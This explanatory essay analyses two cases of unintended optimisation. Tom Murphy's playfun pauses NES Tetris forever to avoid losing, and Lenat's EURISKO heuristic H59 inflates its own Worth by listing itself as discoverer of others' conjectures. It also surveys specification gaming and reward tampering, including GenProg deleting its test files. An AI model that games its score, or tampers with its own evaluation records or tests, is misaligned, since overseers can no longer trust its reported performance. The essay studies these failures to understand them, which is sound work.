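# Unintended strategies in game-playing and discovery programs: the Tetris pause and EURISKO's credit-taking rule

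## Objectives, search and the ways a program can surprise its maker

An unintended strategy is behaviour that scores well by a program's own measure but that the program's maker did not foresee and may not have wanted. Researchers who build programs that search for good solutions have shared stories of such behaviour for decades. Two of those stories, about thirty years apart, concern a program that played Nintendo games and a program that looked for new ideas in mathematics and other fields.

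In *The First Level of Super Mario Bros. is Easy with Lexicographic Orderings* (2013), the programmer Tom Murphy described a program that took a short recording of a person playing a Nintendo game, worked out which values in the console's memory tended to rise during play, and searched for button presses that made those values rise further. Murphy reported that in Tetris, the falling-block game, the program placed pieces worse than random placement would have and completed no lines. It pressed pause just before the piece that would have ended the game, and never resumed play.

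Douglas Lenat built the other program, EURISKO, at Stanford University to discover new concepts and new heuristics, the rules of thumb that guide search. EURISKO gave each concept and heuristic a rating called Worth, from 0 to 1000. One of the first heuristics it produced, H59, quickly reached 999. *EURISKO*, Lenat's 1983 paper on the project, describes how he monitored the rule until he saw that it listed itself as one of the discoverers whenever a highly rated conjecture appeared.

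### Objective functions and stand-ins

An objective function is the numerical rule a program uses to rank outcomes and choose what to do. Researchers who evolve digital organisms call it a fitness function. In reinforcement learning, where a program learns by trial and error from a numerical signal, it is usually called reward. Worth had a related role in EURISKO, which preferred rules with higher Worth, other things being equal.

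The scoring rule is nearly always a stand-in for something the maker cannot write as a formula. Someone who wants a simulated creature to walk well has to measure speed or distance instead. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collects many examples of the unintended results. In work from 1994, Karl Sims scored simulated creatures by their average ground speed over ten simulated seconds, hoping for limbs or snake-like motion, but got tall, rigid bodies that fell over. Peter Krcah later bred creatures to jump and scored them by the greatest height their centre of gravity reached. Some of the winners were towers that never moved. He changed the score to the height gained by whichever block had started lowest, and the search produced a heavy head on a long pole, which toppled and swung its foot into the air, earning nearly ten times the earlier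 jumping score.

Each of Krcah's formulas is a fair measure of jumping when the creatures being compared jump, but it measures something else when they don't. Experts also leave out conditions that seem too obvious to state. Christian Gagné's team, for example, evolved a lens system that beat the best published designs by a factor of two but contained one lens more than 20 metres thick.

A hypothetical Tetris program illustrates the mechanism. Its maker wants it to complete lines, but it ranks moves by the points gained over the next few seconds. Each piece that lands earns 10 points, and each completed line earns 100. In the middle of a game, the program compares three moves.

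| Candidate move | Result within the next few seconds | Stand-in score |
|---|---|---|
| Drop the piece at once, leaving a hole | Two pieces land | 20 |
| Slide the piece across into a gap that it fits | One piece lands; the completed line comes just after the count stops | 10 |
| Pause | Nothing lands | 0 |

The program drops the piece because dropping scores 20 points and sliding scores 10. The maker would have preferred the slide, which is worth at least 110 points over a slightly longer period. Suppose the screen then fills until any further piece ends the game, and losing resets the points counter from 300 to zero. Dropping and sliding now both score −300 and pausing still scores 0, so the program pauses. Its objective function has not changed and contains no instruction about defeat.

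Murphy himself guessed that the program stacked pieces poorly because placing a piece earns a few points, which probably registers as progress. His program compared bytes of memory, not just points, so the figures above illustrate only the logic.

A flaw in a measure does harm only when something searches for high scores. A search procedure generates candidates, scores them and keeps the best, often altering the winners to make the next batch. Let S(x) be the score of a candidate x and V(x) its value to the maker. The program returns the candidate with the largest S among those it has tried, but this does not guarantee a high V. If S(x) = V(x) + e(x), where e is the error in the score, a candidate can come first because V is large or because e is large. A candidate with a very large e is more likely to turn up among millions than among three, and the search will tend to select it.

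The search spaces in these cases are far too big for anyone to inspect beforehand. A Nintendo controller has eight buttons, which gives 256 combinations for each frame, and the game runs at 60 frames a second. Lenat also had EURISKO design ships for a war game. He counted about 50 parameters for a single ship, with roughly ten values each, which makes about 10<sup>50</sup> designs. Better search can also make a small flaw matter more. Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues pointed out in *Specification gaming* (2020) that a strong learning algorithm may reach an intricate solution far from the intended one, where a weaker algorithm would have stayed closer to it.

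### Where the surprise arises

A program can succeed unexpectedly because the rules of the game have a gap, because the objective differs from what its maker intended, or because the program interferes with the scoring.

A rule loophole is a legal move or design that wins because of a gap in the game's rules or simulator. EURISKO's war-game fleets are the clear example. Lenat developed fleets with the program and used them to win the national tournament of Traveller Trillion Credit Squadron, a game of futuristic naval combat, in 1981 and 1982. He attributed the designs to "loopholes" that the game's designers had not foreseen, and he doubted that the designs held much insight into real warfare. But he wanted to win the tournament, so what the program optimised was close to what he wanted. The tournament's directors had more cause for complaint, and they changed the rules.

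Such gaps do frustrate a maker who uses a simulator in place of the real world. Lehman and colleagues report that in 1997 Robert Feldt tried to evolve software to brake aircraft landing on a carrier, and got almost perfect scores almost immediately. The evolved controllers applied forces so large that the number overflowed and the simulator sometimes recorded a force of zero. They were exploiting a loophole in the simulator, and because Feldt wanted brakes that worked, this was also specification gaming. The two labels can overlap because "loophole in the simulator" describes where the gap is, while "specification gaming" depends on whether the result missed the maker's purpose.

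Specification gaming means scoring well on the stated objective without doing what the maker meant it to measure. Krakovna and colleagues illustrate it with a robot arm whose task was to stack a red Lego block on a blue one. The reward depended on the height of the red block's bottom face, so the arm flipped the block over instead of stacking it. Anthropic's *Reward tampering* defines specification gaming in much the same way, contrasting the letter of a model's training with its spirit.

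The Tetris pause fits this label better than the others, but only loosely, because Murphy never wrote a specification of good Tetris; his program derived its objective from his recorded play. One could also call the pause a rule loophole, since the game lets any player pause for as long as they like. But pausing only prevents a loss, and the lower score that would follow, by stopping the play that Murphy had set out to automate.

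Reward tampering means raising the score by altering the scoring process or its records rather than by doing the task better. In *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019) distinguish the intended reward, which would encourage the task the designer has in mind, from the observed reward, which is the number the program receives. The reward process that produces this number consists of an implemented function, a mechanism that gathers the function's input and sometimes a channel through which a user can update the function. A program can interfere with the function or with the information that goes into it.

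GenProg, a system that evolves repairs for faulty software, once produced a candidate that interfered with the input to its fitness function. The function compared each candidate's output with target answers stored in text files. The candidate deleted those files, and because there was nothing left to compare, the unchanged scoring code gave perfect scores to that candidate and all the others.

H59 is closer to tampering with the inputs to an evaluation than to changing its formula. Lenat, who called it a "finessing" of the evaluation mechanism, described a false entry in the list of discoverers and no change to the calculation of Worth. The comparison with the work of Everitt and colleagues is loose, because they analyse an agent that chooses actions in an environment to maximise its total reward, whereas H59 was one rule among many in a larger program and altered that program's own records.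 Lenat's account doesn't require H59, or EURISKO as a whole, to have represented a high rating as a goal. It requires only that a rule happened to write its own name on the list and gained credit as a result.

Other writers draw these boundaries differently. Everitt and colleagues do not count gaming a reward function as reward tampering. Krakovna and colleagues, a group that includes Everitt, treat simulator bugs and reward tampering as parts of the specification gaming problem. A reply in the comments under the copy of *Specification gaming* on the web forum LessWrong treats capturing the task in a reward function as a problem of design, and tampering and mistaken assumptions about the environment as problems of implementation. Even a perfect objective could therefore fail if the simulator is flawed or the program can edit its score. The narrower labels are worth keeping because the problems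 need different repairs. A better formula for Worth would not have stopped H59 if the rule could still write to the records that the formula used.

### What "surprising" and "emergent" mean

Lehman and colleagues define surprise as an outcome that differs significantly from expectations, and they treat it as part of the experimenter's subjective experience. In 1843 Ada Lovelace wrote that the Analytical Engine, Charles Babbage's design for a mechanical computer, had "no pretension to originate anything". Alan Turing, answering her in 1950, turned the remark into a question about whether machines can surprise him. *What got lost in translation*, from the University of Birmingham, describes this translation as peculiar, and the two questions do differ, because a machine can originate nothing and still surprise someone who has failed to work out the consequences of its instructions.

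Failing to predict what a program will do is normal, even for the person who wrote it. Many programs have to be run before anyone can know the outcome. Once known, the outcome looks obvious, which psychologists call hindsight bias, and Lehman and colleagues ask readers to allow for it. The order in which readers learn of the examples also matters. Murphy's paper describes long pauses in another game, Bubble Bobble, before it discusses Tetris, so someone who reads it in order has some warning.

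Surprise is also a poor sign that something has gone wrong. Krakovna and colleagues place the flipped Lego block on the same spectrum as move 37, which the Go program AlphaGo played against Lee Sedol and which astonished human experts and helped it win. They know of no objective way to tell welcome solutions from unwelcome ones. Whether a solution is welcome depends on what the program's maker wanted.

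In *Testing for Emergence in Artificial Life*, Ronald, Sipper and Capcarrère complained that researchers used the word "emergent" too freely, and they proposed a test with three conditions. A designer builds the system by specifying local interactions in one language. An observer who knows the design describes the running system in a different language. The causal link between the two descriptions is not obvious to that observer. In their view, simulated birds that formed a flock by following three steering rules passed the test in 1987 but arguably no longer pass, because the technique has become familiar. They did not count a robot's wall-following as emergent, since anyone who knew of its wall-seeking and obstacle-avoiding behaviours could predict it. By this test H59, EURISKO's credit-taking rule, would have qualified while Lenat was still puzzled by it and might have stopped qualifying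 soon afterwards.

For the cases here, it is enough to call behaviour emergent if nobody wrote it in by hand. The Tetris pause is emergent because Murphy gave no instruction to pause before a defeat, and so is H59, which EURISKO synthesised. The fleets are only partly emergent, because Lenat regularly removed heuristics he thought invalid and rewarded those he liked. He credited himself with about 60 per cent of the first victory and the program with about 40 per cent.

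### Kinds of evidence

What anyone can conclude about an unintended strategy depends on the kind of record behind it.

- A case report is an account of one observed run, usually by the system's maker, without a control or a repeat. If the reporter is reliable, it shows that the behaviour happened at least once. The Tetris pause and H59 both rest on reports of this kind.
- A public contest has outside witnesses and rules that the maker did not set. It can confirm that a design won, but not how much of the design came from the program.
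- Surviving code lets other people check whether the reported mechanism exists and could produce the behaviour, and sometimes lets them run it again. Murphy released his source code with his paper.
- A collection can show that similar behaviour turns up in unrelated systems. It cannot give a rate, because people send in their striking cases and editors choose among them; Lehman and colleagues printed 32 anecdotes from 90 submissions.
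- A controlled experiment changes one condition and holds the rest fixed, so it can identify a cause, at least in the setting that the experimenters chose.
- Operating records, such as logs of systems at work, can show how often a behaviour occurs in use, to the extent that the monitoring catches it.

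## The Tetris pause: Tom Murphy's report of one run

Murphy published his account of the pause on 1 April 2013 at SIGBOVIK, an annual gathering at Carnegie Mellon University for joke papers in computer science. It starts on page 112 of the Association for Computational Heresy's *A Record of the Proceedings of SIGBOVIK 2013* (2013). The work appears to be genuine, though a reader could fairly suspect a joke given the venue. Murphy added a disclaimer that it was "100% real", released the code, and described his bugs and arbitrary constants in far more detail than a spoof would need.

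The system has two programs: learnfun, which derives numerical tests for progress from the recording of human play, and playfun, which searches for button presses that do well on those tests. Murphy wanted a method that would work on any game, so neither program contains the rules of Tetris or any description of good play.

### How learnfun derives an objective

The Nintendo console has 2,048 bytes of general-purpose memory, and each byte holds a number from 0 to 255. Memory was so scarce that game programmers usually kept important information at fixed addresses. For example, Super Mario Bros. has one byte for the number of lives, one for the current world and one for the level within that world. Learnfun reads these bytes at every frame of the recording and ignores the picture and sound. For simplicity, Murphy assumes that winning always makes some value go up.

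A single byte often fails this test even when the player is doing well. When Mario moves from World 1-4 to World 2-1, for example, the level number drops from 4 to 1. Comparing world and level together, with the world first, solves the problem. This is lexicographic ordering, the rule used to order words in a dictionary. The pair (a, b) ranks below (c, d) if a < c, or if a = c and b < d, so (1, 4) ranks below (2, 1).

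Learnfun compares two snapshots of memory by going down a list of addresses, which can be any length, until it finds one where the snapshots differ. The snapshot with the smaller byte at that address ranks lower. A list is *valid* for a recording if no snapshot ranks below the one before it. It is *tight* if every address on it is used to decide at least one comparison between neighbouring snapshots, which excludes bytes that never change. Learnfun starts with an empty list and adds random addresses that keep it valid and tight, one at a time, until none remain. Because the choice is random, two runs on the same recording can produce different lists.

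The resulting lists can mix unrelated facts. Murphy prints a list of 43 addresses for Super Mario Bros. that he had a low opinion of. It showed no change for long stretches of play and rose smoothly only between levels, when the game ignores the controller and some timers are probably running.

Murphy also found that orderings for the whole recording were not enough. Mario sometimes has to step back to get round an obstacle, so his horizontal position cannot appear early in a list that must never fall. Besides making 50 orderings from everything after the first button press, Learnfun therefore makes three from each tenth of the recording and more from snapshots spaced 100, 250 or 1,000 frames apart, which skip brief setbacks and pick up slow growth.

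An ordering from one slice may be useless elsewhere, so each one gets a weight. Learnfun collects all the values that an ordering takes over the whole recording, removes duplicates and sorts them. The *value fraction* of a snapshot is its place in that sorted list, counting from zero, divided by the length of the list. The weight is then

weight = value fraction of the last snapshot − value fraction of the first,

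with zero in place of any negative result.

Suppose a recording runs from World 1-1 to World 2-1. From a slice that covers only World 1, learnfun could pick the level byte alone, because its value never decreases in that slice. The table compares the level byte with the world-level pair.

| Place in the recording | Value fraction for (world, level) | Value fraction for level alone |
|---|---|---|
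| 1-1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1-2 | 0.2 | 0.25 |
| 1-3 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| 1-4 | 0.6 | 0.75 |
| 2-1 | 0.8 | 0 |
| Weight | 0.8 | 0 |

The level byte ends where it began and gets no weight, while the pair gets 0.8.

For most of the project the weights were wrong. The code treated the value fraction before the first snapshot as zero, so the formula gave only the last value fraction. An ordering whose value fraction fell from 0.9 to 0.4 got a weight of 0.4 when it should have got none. Murphy noticed this only when he wrote out the formula for the paper. Just before that, a run of about a thousand processor hours had got Mario onto a ledge of coins in World 1-2, where he stayed until time ran out. After Murphy fixed the weights, Mario took the coins, jumped down and finished the level on the first attempt. Murphy then ran the corrected program on the other games, so this bug does not explain what happened in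 Tetris.

### How playfun chooses buttons

Murphy first tried the obvious search, which tests all 256 button combinations at every frame and keeps the best. Mario twitched on the spot, because a single frame of input rarely changes anything soon enough to measure. Real players hold a button down for many frames.

Playfun therefore builds its moves from motifs, ten-frame chunks of button presses cut from the human recording. The more often a motif occurs in the recording, the more likely playfun is to pick it in a random draw. It strings motifs together into futures, candidate sequences of 50 to 800 frames, and keeps 40 of them at any time. Playfun can try these out in advance because the game runs in an emulator, a program that imitates the console. The emulator can save its complete state and return to it later, and the same buttons from the same state always give the same result.

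1. Playfun cuts the first ten frames off each future and treats them as candidates for the next move. If some candidates are identical, it adds random motifs to make up the number.
2. For each candidate it restores the saved state, plays the ten frames and then tries all the futures from that point. It compares memory at the end of each future with memory at the start of the round.
3. It commits to the candidate with the best "optimistic" score. This score counts only the futures in which the objectives rise, so it is never negative.
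4. It rates every future by its results across all the candidates, with losses included. It drops the five worst and replaces seven other poor ones with altered copies of the best.
5. It extends the remaining futures with random motifs and begins again.

For every ten frames of actual play, playfun tested each of forty candidates against each of forty futures, a total of 1,600 trials. On Murphy's computer, 1,000 frames, or about 16 seconds of the game, took about an hour to compute. The program also occasionally went back several hundred frames, tested variations on what it had already done, and kept any that scored better.

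The limit of 800 frames, about 13 seconds, is one of the constants Murphy liked least. When Mario dies, memory hardly changes at first, and the objectives show a loss only when the game returns him to a checkpoint. A future therefore has to run past that moment before playfun can avoid the death.

Playfun could pause Tetris because Murphy's recording included the Start button, which pauses the game during play. The first fifth of the recording consists of menus for choosing the mode, music and so on, and the player needs Start to get through them. Learnfun ignores memory from before the first button press, but Start was still among the Tetris motifs, and playfun could draw it at any moment. Altered copies of a future can also introduce Start, because one of the alterations swaps it with Select.

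In his discussion of Bubble Bobble, Murphy explains in more detail why playfun could press Start. Entering the game takes two presses of Start, so the second became part of the motifs. His explanation implies that if the recording had contained only one press, at the very beginning, playfun could not have used the button unless an alteration supplied it.

### The run

Playfun had trouble starting a game of Tetris. For several seconds it kept entering the menu and going back to the title screen. Once play began, the game itself made the pieces fall, but Murphy judged playfun's placement of them worse than random. He based this on what he saw, and reports no random player for comparison. As the screen filled up, a little of the play looked like Tetris, which he thinks happened because some futures now reached the end of the game. Playfun completed no lines before the final pause. Murphy describes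 that pause in one sentence and a picture caption, and does not say how many frames it lasted before the run ended.

Murphy guessed that points for placing pieces encouraged the poor stacking, and later studies of the game's code partly support him. According to *Nintendo NES Tetris bugs and mechanics explained*, a piece that lands without completing a line earns points only if the player holds Down to make it fall faster and keeps holding until it locks into place. Murphy was therefore right that the score favours getting pieces down quickly.

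Other values in the game's memory also rise during play, besides the score. Data Crystal's *Tetris (NES, Nintendo)/RAM map*, a wiki page on what each byte of that memory holds, lists one counter for the pieces dealt since the console was switched on and separate counters for each of the seven shapes. All of these go up however badly the player stacks the pieces. Some curves in Murphy's graph of the Tetris objectives jump upward whenever a piece lands, which he took as a sign that those objectives included the score. Piece counters would produce much the same jumps.

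No entry on Data Crystal's list counts holes in the stack or measures its height. A person sees a hole at once, but learnfun would have to represent it with an ordering of the bytes for individual cells that happened to rise as the human player kept the stack tidy.

The short length of the futures made things worse. *Applying Artificial Intelligence to Nintendo Tetris*, which works through the game's machine code, gives the falling speed at the slowest level as one row every 48 frames. The visible board has 20 rows, so a piece left to itself needs more than 860 frames to reach the floor of an empty board, which is longer than the longest future. With Down held (a soft drop), it takes about 40 frames. Early in a slow game, then, a future could hardly include a piece landing unless it also included a soft drop. A completed line needs at least three pieces in suitable places, and a string of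 random motifs will seldom put them there.

When the stack is so tall that a piece falls only two or three rows, a future of several hundred frames can cover several landings and the end of the game. This fits Murphy's remark that play improved slightly near the end, and it would also explain why playfun did not react to the danger until the stack was nearly at the top.

### Why pausing could score best

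The hypothetical Tetris program in the previous section compared moves by points alone. A closer imitation of playfun needs orderings of bytes and a set of futures. The numbers here are still invented. Suppose that learnfun has found two orderings:

- pieces dealt, then points, with a weight of 0.6
- the high byte of a frame counter, then its low byte, with a weight of 0.3.

A future's score is the total weight of the orderings that have gone up, minus the total weight of those that have gone down. At the start of the round, the game has dealt 30 pieces, the player has 25 points, and the counter is at (12, 200). Each future lasts 60 frames, which takes the counter to (13, 4), because the low byte returns to zero after 255 and the high byte goes up by one.

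| What happens in the future | Pieces, points | Counter | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| There is room, and a piece lands | 31, 27 | 13, 4 | 0.6 + 0.3 = 0.9 |
| There is no room, and the game ends and resets | 0, 0 | 13, 4 | −0.6 + 0.3 = −0.3 |
| The game stays paused | 30, 25 | 13, 4 | 0 + 0.3 = 0.3 |

While there is room on the board, playing on beats pausing by 0.9 to 0.3. When the board is full, pausing wins.

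To see why the pause lasts, suppose the board is full and playfun has ten futures, three of which include a press of Start. If playfun pauses now, the game stays paused in seven futures, which score 0.3 each, for a total of 2.1. In the other three, playfun presses Start, resumes the game and loses, which adds nothing because the optimistic score ignores losses. If playfun plays on, it loses in seven futures and presses Start in time to pause in the other three, which score 0.3 each, for a total of 0.9. Pausing has the higher total, so playfun pauses.

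Playfun next chooses between waiting and resuming. The totals are again 2.1 and 0.9, with waiting ahead, so it waits. It will keep waiting as long as Start is uncommon in its futures and none of them leads to a better result. If eight of the ten futures contained Start, waiting would score only 0.6 and resuming 2.4.

The example rests on two assumptions about the real game. One is that some counter in the learned objectives keeps rising during a pause. Murphy suggests this for Bubble Bobble, writing that a paused game "probably" looked like modest progress because bytes such as the music cursor, which tracks the position in the tune, were still advancing. He does not say this about Tetris, so applying the explanation there is an inference.

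There is some evidence that a frame counter kept rising while the game was paused. Murphy's graph of the Tetris objectives appears to include frame counters, which climb smoothly through the whole recording. The code listing in *Applying Artificial Intelligence to Nintendo Tetris* includes a routine that interrupts the game at every frame and adds one to a two-byte counter. The same analysis puts pausing in the same mode as ordinary play, with no sign that the interrupts stop. However, it does not cover the pause routine itself, and Murphy does not name the bytes that rose while his game was paused.

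The other assumption is that losing lowers the bytes that playfun compares, and does so before the simulated future ends. This would depend on which bytes learnfun had chosen. For example, the counter of all pieces since the console was switched on keeps its value from one game to the next, so losing would barely affect comparisons under an ordering that began with it. Murphy says only that the end of the game was "probably" visible in some futures. The pause suggests that the bytes that did fall had enough weight, but this is reasoning backward from the result.

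### The other games

Waiting had already caused problems while Murphy was developing the program. Playfun adjusts the weights of its motifs during play, raising those that seem to bring progress. Sometimes "press no buttons" gained so much weight that all 40 futures consisted of waiting. Murphy attributed this to frame counters and the music cursor, which make waiting a small local improvement. He set upper and lower limits on each motif's weight and made sure that some futures were always completely random. These episodes are better evidence for his explanation than the Tetris pause, because they happened more than once and there was no imminent defeat that could also explain the waiting.

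The limits did not remove the cause, because waiting still earned a small reward. On the coin ledge in World 1-2, where Mario had to turn back to make progress, the same counters helped keep him jumping against a wall.

Bubble Bobble is the closest comparison with Tetris. At first the program used dying as a quick way to reach the corner of the screen, where a new life starts almost at once. On its last life it played more carefully and paused when the position looked bad. One pause lasted about a thousand frames, or 17 seconds. The program then resumed and killed three monsters in quick succession. It later reached level 5, while Murphy's own recording stops at the start of level 4.

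The search kept running during that pause, so playfun in effect gained time to search while the monsters stood still. Every round cut ten frames off the front of each future and added random motifs at the end. A thousand frames make 100 rounds, and 80 are enough to use up even the longest future, so by the end of the pause playfun was working with entirely new material.

Tetris probably offered no such way out. According to *Nintendo NES Tetris bugs and mechanics explained*, the game ends when a piece appears on top of filled cells and locks there without having moved. A player can sometimes slide the new piece free, but when that isn't possible, no sequence of buttons helps, and a longer search will find nothing better than waiting. Murphy doesn't report whether his last piece could have been moved. If it couldn't, that would explain why this pause never ended when the other one did.

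Murphy was reluctant to forbid the Start button. It often turned up in play "in annoying ways", but in Bubble Bobble it had helped playfun get past a set of bad futures. A ban would have prevented this as well as the Tetris pause. He suggested letting playfun skip a turn instead, which might give it the same benefit without stopping the game.

### Whether the program "wanted" not to lose

Murphy ends his account of the Tetris run with a joke: "Truly, the only winning move is not to play." Playfun's behavior in Super Mario Bros. is evidence against taking this to mean that the program understood defeat and refused to accept it, because it had plenty of chances to avoid losing in that game and did not take them.

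After finishing World 1-2 for the first time, Mario jumped straight into the first pit of World 1-3, which was an easy one. Murphy believes the jump was the best of the available futures by the program's measure. The objective did not include the number of lives, dying set Mario back only about one screen, and the other futures probably made no progress. The hero of Hudson's Adventure Island, another running and jumping game, also fell into holes, and Murphy suspected the same reason.

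Playfun's behavior in Mario and Bubble Bobble is consistent with a program that only compared bytes. Such a program should avoid a death that lowers the bytes in its orderings and ignore any other. If playfun had been trying to avoid defeat, it should also have tried to keep a free life, but in Bubble Bobble it wasted its early lives and played carefully only on the last.

In World 1-3, Mario kept jumping to his death until Murphy counted the attempt as a failure. In Pac-Man, playfun got so far from the remaining dots that none of the futures it tried reached one. With nothing left to gain, it ran into the ghosts and died with 13 dots uneaten. These runs count against the idea that playfun was indifferent only to single lives and still wanted to avoid losing the whole game. They do not rule out every sense of "wanting", since a short-sighted player who hated losing might have done the same,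 but the word isn't needed to explain them. The bytes account explains why playfun avoided defeat in some games but not in others, which a general wish not to lose does not explain.

This test has limits. Murphy's explanation of the pit jump is his interpretation of a single surprising moment, and he reports no second run with lives added to the objective. He also does not say whether the motifs for Super Mario Bros. or Pac-Man included Start. If they did not, playfun could not have paused those games, whatever its objective.

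The same search also found tricks that pleased Murphy. In one run, Mario bounced off a Goomba, a small walking enemy, and rose toward the feet of another one above him. This should have hurt him, but the game treats any contact as a stomp if Mario is moving downward, and he had just passed the top of his jump. The second bounce carried him up to a platform that he could not otherwise have reached. Murphy was delighted with this loophole because he wanted Mario to get further through the level. Playfun used the same comparison of bytes whether a trick was clever or bad, and in Super Mario Bros. higher bytes usually meant that Mario had got further.

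### One run

For every game except Super Mario Bros., Murphy reports the program's first run on one short recording, with the settings he had tuned on Mario. He also reports every game he tried. Both facts count in his favour, because he did not pick the most amusing Tetris result from many runs or leave out games in which nothing interesting happened.

Murphy made only one Tetris run, and chance affected it at several points. Learnfun picked addresses at random, playfun drew and altered motifs at random, and a different recording would have given both programs different material. If only one such run in twenty ended in a lasting pause, Murphy would still have had a 5 per cent chance of seeing one. His result is therefore compatible with the pause being very common or fairly rare.

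Replaying the run would not narrow this down, because the emulator is deterministic and the saved button presses will always produce the same pause. A replay can confirm that the game stopped where Murphy said it did, but a new estimate of p needs new random draws. In *Learnfun and Playfun*, the abstract of a later conference talk, Murphy claimed that the method worked on "dozens of games without modification" and promised new results, some of them "hilariously bad". The abstract gives no count of pauses.

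The run also does not show which of the possible causes were responsible for the pause. The explanation given here is that Start was available, a counter rose during the pause, and defeat lowered other bytes. Each factor could be tested by running Tetris many times with and without it, for example by removing only the frame counters from the objectives. If playfun then resumed and lost, the counters had been keeping it paused, but if it still paused, they were not needed.

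The effect of more computing power is also untested. A commenter in the forum thread *Wireheading :)* expected the program to pause even if it searched far enough ahead to complete lines. That seems right for a position that is already lost, but a program that could complete lines would reach such positions less often.

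## EURISKO's credit-taking rule: Douglas Lenat's report

Murphy's playfun could press any button on the controller, but it could not change the orderings it used to judge the result. By contrast, Lenat designed EURISKO so that its rules could edit almost all of the program, including one another and the records behind their own ratings. H59 reached its Worth of 999 through one of those records.

### Why Lenat built EURISKO

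EURISKO's predecessor was AM (Automated Mathematician), which Lenat wrote for his doctorate at Stanford. AM started with concepts from set theory, such as equality and union, and used 243 heuristics to modify and combine them. The journalist George Johnson, in *Eurisko, the Computer with a Mind of its Own* (1984), describes how it progressed from sets to whole numbers, arithmetic and primes, but began to find fewer worthwhile concepts after about 200 discoveries. It defined numbers that were both odd and even, for example. The share of its concepts that were any good fell from 62.5 per cent to less than 10. Lenat came to believe that the heuristics were at fault, because they dealt with sets and were of little use in number theory, and AM could not invent new ones to suit the fields it had reached.

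The obvious remedy was to make heuristics one more subject for the program to explore. Lenat began trying this in 1976 and reports that "time after time, the results were terrible". He eventually traced the trouble to the way AM stored its ideas. AM held each mathematical concept as a short test written in Lisp, the same language as the program. The test for a set of sets checks that something is a set and that each of its elements is a set. Replacing "set" with "list" throughout gives a test for a list of lists, which is also a sensible idea. But the condition or action of a single heuristic could run to more than a page of Lisp, and a blind change to that much code usually breaks it.

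In EURISKO, Lenat split each heuristic into many small labelled parts, one for each kind of condition or action. Over six years the average piece of code shrank from 60 lines to 3, and altering heuristics began to produce useful ones. In a companion paper, Lenat (1983) proposed a single model of theory formation that covers the discovery of both new heuristics and new concepts.

### Units, Worth and the record of creators

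EURISKO keeps each concept in a *unit*, a named record with slots for facts about the concept. Slots whose names begin with "My" describe the unit as data inside the program, while the others describe the thing it stands for. Here are some of the slots from the unit Lenat prints for the energy gun, a weapon in the war game that EURISKO later played:

| Slot | Entry | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Worth | 100, originally 500 | How useful energy guns are on a ship |
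| MyWorth | 400, originally 500 | How useful this unit has been to EURISKO |
| MyCreator | DLenat | The person who typed in the unit, or the heuristic that made it |
| MyTimeOfCreation | 4 June 1981 | When the unit came into being |

The Worth of energy guns fell because simulated battles showed that enough armour made a ship immune to them. Their MyWorth fell because EURISKO gained little from the time it spent looking for analogies between energy guns and other weapons. Lenat lists several things that count towards a unit's usefulness to the program, including its compactness, the computer time it has wasted and the analogies it has led to. He gives no formula and does not say how much credit a heuristic received for a discovery. He calls H59's rating simply Worth.

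Lenat included the record of creators so that the heuristics could detect patterns in, for example, all the units that one person had entered, or all the attempts by a new heuristic to produce examples. He accepted the extra storage this required.

EURISKO organised its work into topics, such as games or number theory. Each topic had an agenda, a list of tasks with ratings and reasons attached. A task might be to find examples of a concept or to generalise it. EURISKO worked through them as follows:

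1. It took the task at the top of the agenda and checked whether the reasons for it still held. If its rating had dropped below that of the next task, it went back into the list.
2. It collected the heuristics attached to the concept in question, or to more general versions of that concept.
3. It ran those that applied, usually for about a minute each.
4. It recorded the time and memory used and any new units, and decided whether to put the task back on the agenda.

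EURISKO considered worth, among other things, when choosing between heuristics in this process. Other things being equal, it also favoured heuristics that were more specific, faster, older or less likely to interrupt the user with questions.

Heuristics were units too, so a heuristic that modified concepts could also modify heuristics, and Lenat saw no need for a separate class of rules about rules. In *Overview of EURISKO* (1981), Russell Greiner, who worked with Lenat on the language beneath the program, presents this openness as the main advance on AM. AM could neither reason about nor change the function that computed how interesting a concept was. In EURISKO nearly everything was explicit, and the functions that edited ordinary facts could also edit the program's own components.

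One episode shows the arrangement working as Lenat intended. EURISKO had used a heuristic called H12 many times, and another heuristic recommended generalising anything with a long record of success. A third heuristic did this by replacing an AND in one of H12's conditions with OR. The new version, H12′, was flagged as potentially relevant much more often, but was truly relevant no more often than before. EURISKO deleted it and wrote several new heuristics, each of which would have prevented the mistake. One forbade replacing AND with OR in a heuristic's condition. EURISKO gave each new heuristic only some chance of being followed and recorded how well it did. It kept the rule against replacing AND with OR, along with a variant of one of the others.

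H12′ failed because of its poor record. EURISKO could compare how often the rule signalled that it was relevant with how often it actually was, and H12′ did not change either figure.

### How H59 earned its rating

Lenat and his colleagues examined H59 with some excitement when they saw its rating, but at first they could not see what it was doing so well. They discovered only through careful monitoring that it was taking a share of the credit for other rules' discoveries.

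The loop has four steps. Suppose that heuristic A compares two Lisp functions and conjectures that one is a special case of the other.

1. EURISKO gives the conjecture a high rating and lists A as its discoverer.
2. H59 runs, finds the highly rated conjecture and adds "H59" to the list.
3. EURISKO credits the discoverers on the list, so H59's Worth goes up.
4. The higher Worth gives H59 an advantage when EURISKO next chooses among heuristics, so it gets further chances to add its name.

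The fourth step follows from EURISKO's general preference for rules with high Worth. Lenat does not report how often H59 ran. The rating could have climbed without this step if H59 ran often enough to catch most of the good conjectures.

A longer example shows why the rating went so high. The conjectures and their ratings are invented.

| Conjecture | Made by | Rating | Discoverers on record |
|---|---|---|---|
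| 1 | A | High | A, H59 |
| 2 | A | Low | A |
| 3 | B | High | B, H59 |
| 4 | C | Low | C |
| 5 | A | High | A, H59 |
| 6 | B | Low | B |

H59 has three successes on record, more than any of the heuristics that produced the conjectures. It has no failures, because it never adds its name to a poor conjecture. It therefore appears to be right every time, compared with two times out of three for A and one out of two for B.

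The missing formula therefore matters less than one might expect. H59 would come first if EURISKO counted successes, since it had three, or if EURISKO averaged the ratings of all the conjectures that bore a heuristic's name. It would also come first if the discoverers shared the credit for each conjecture equally, because H59 would get 1.5 credits, A 1 and B 0.5. H59 would rank lower only if EURISKO checked what each heuristic had contributed or penalised H59 for something else.

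EURISKO did check its heuristics for some faults. Each heuristic had a quick test of whether it might apply and a more careful test of whether it did, and EURISKO could detect when the quick test was taking longer than the careful one. Lenat says this happened many times with rules the program had made. For heuristics that proposed conjectures, EURISKO could also record how often they ended in an error. Adding a name to a list is a small job that need not cause an error, so H59 could easily have passed checks like these.

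Lenat caught H59 because its rating was so high that he wanted to know how it worked. If the rating had settled at 700, among those of the other useful heuristics, he might have taken much longer to examine the rule.

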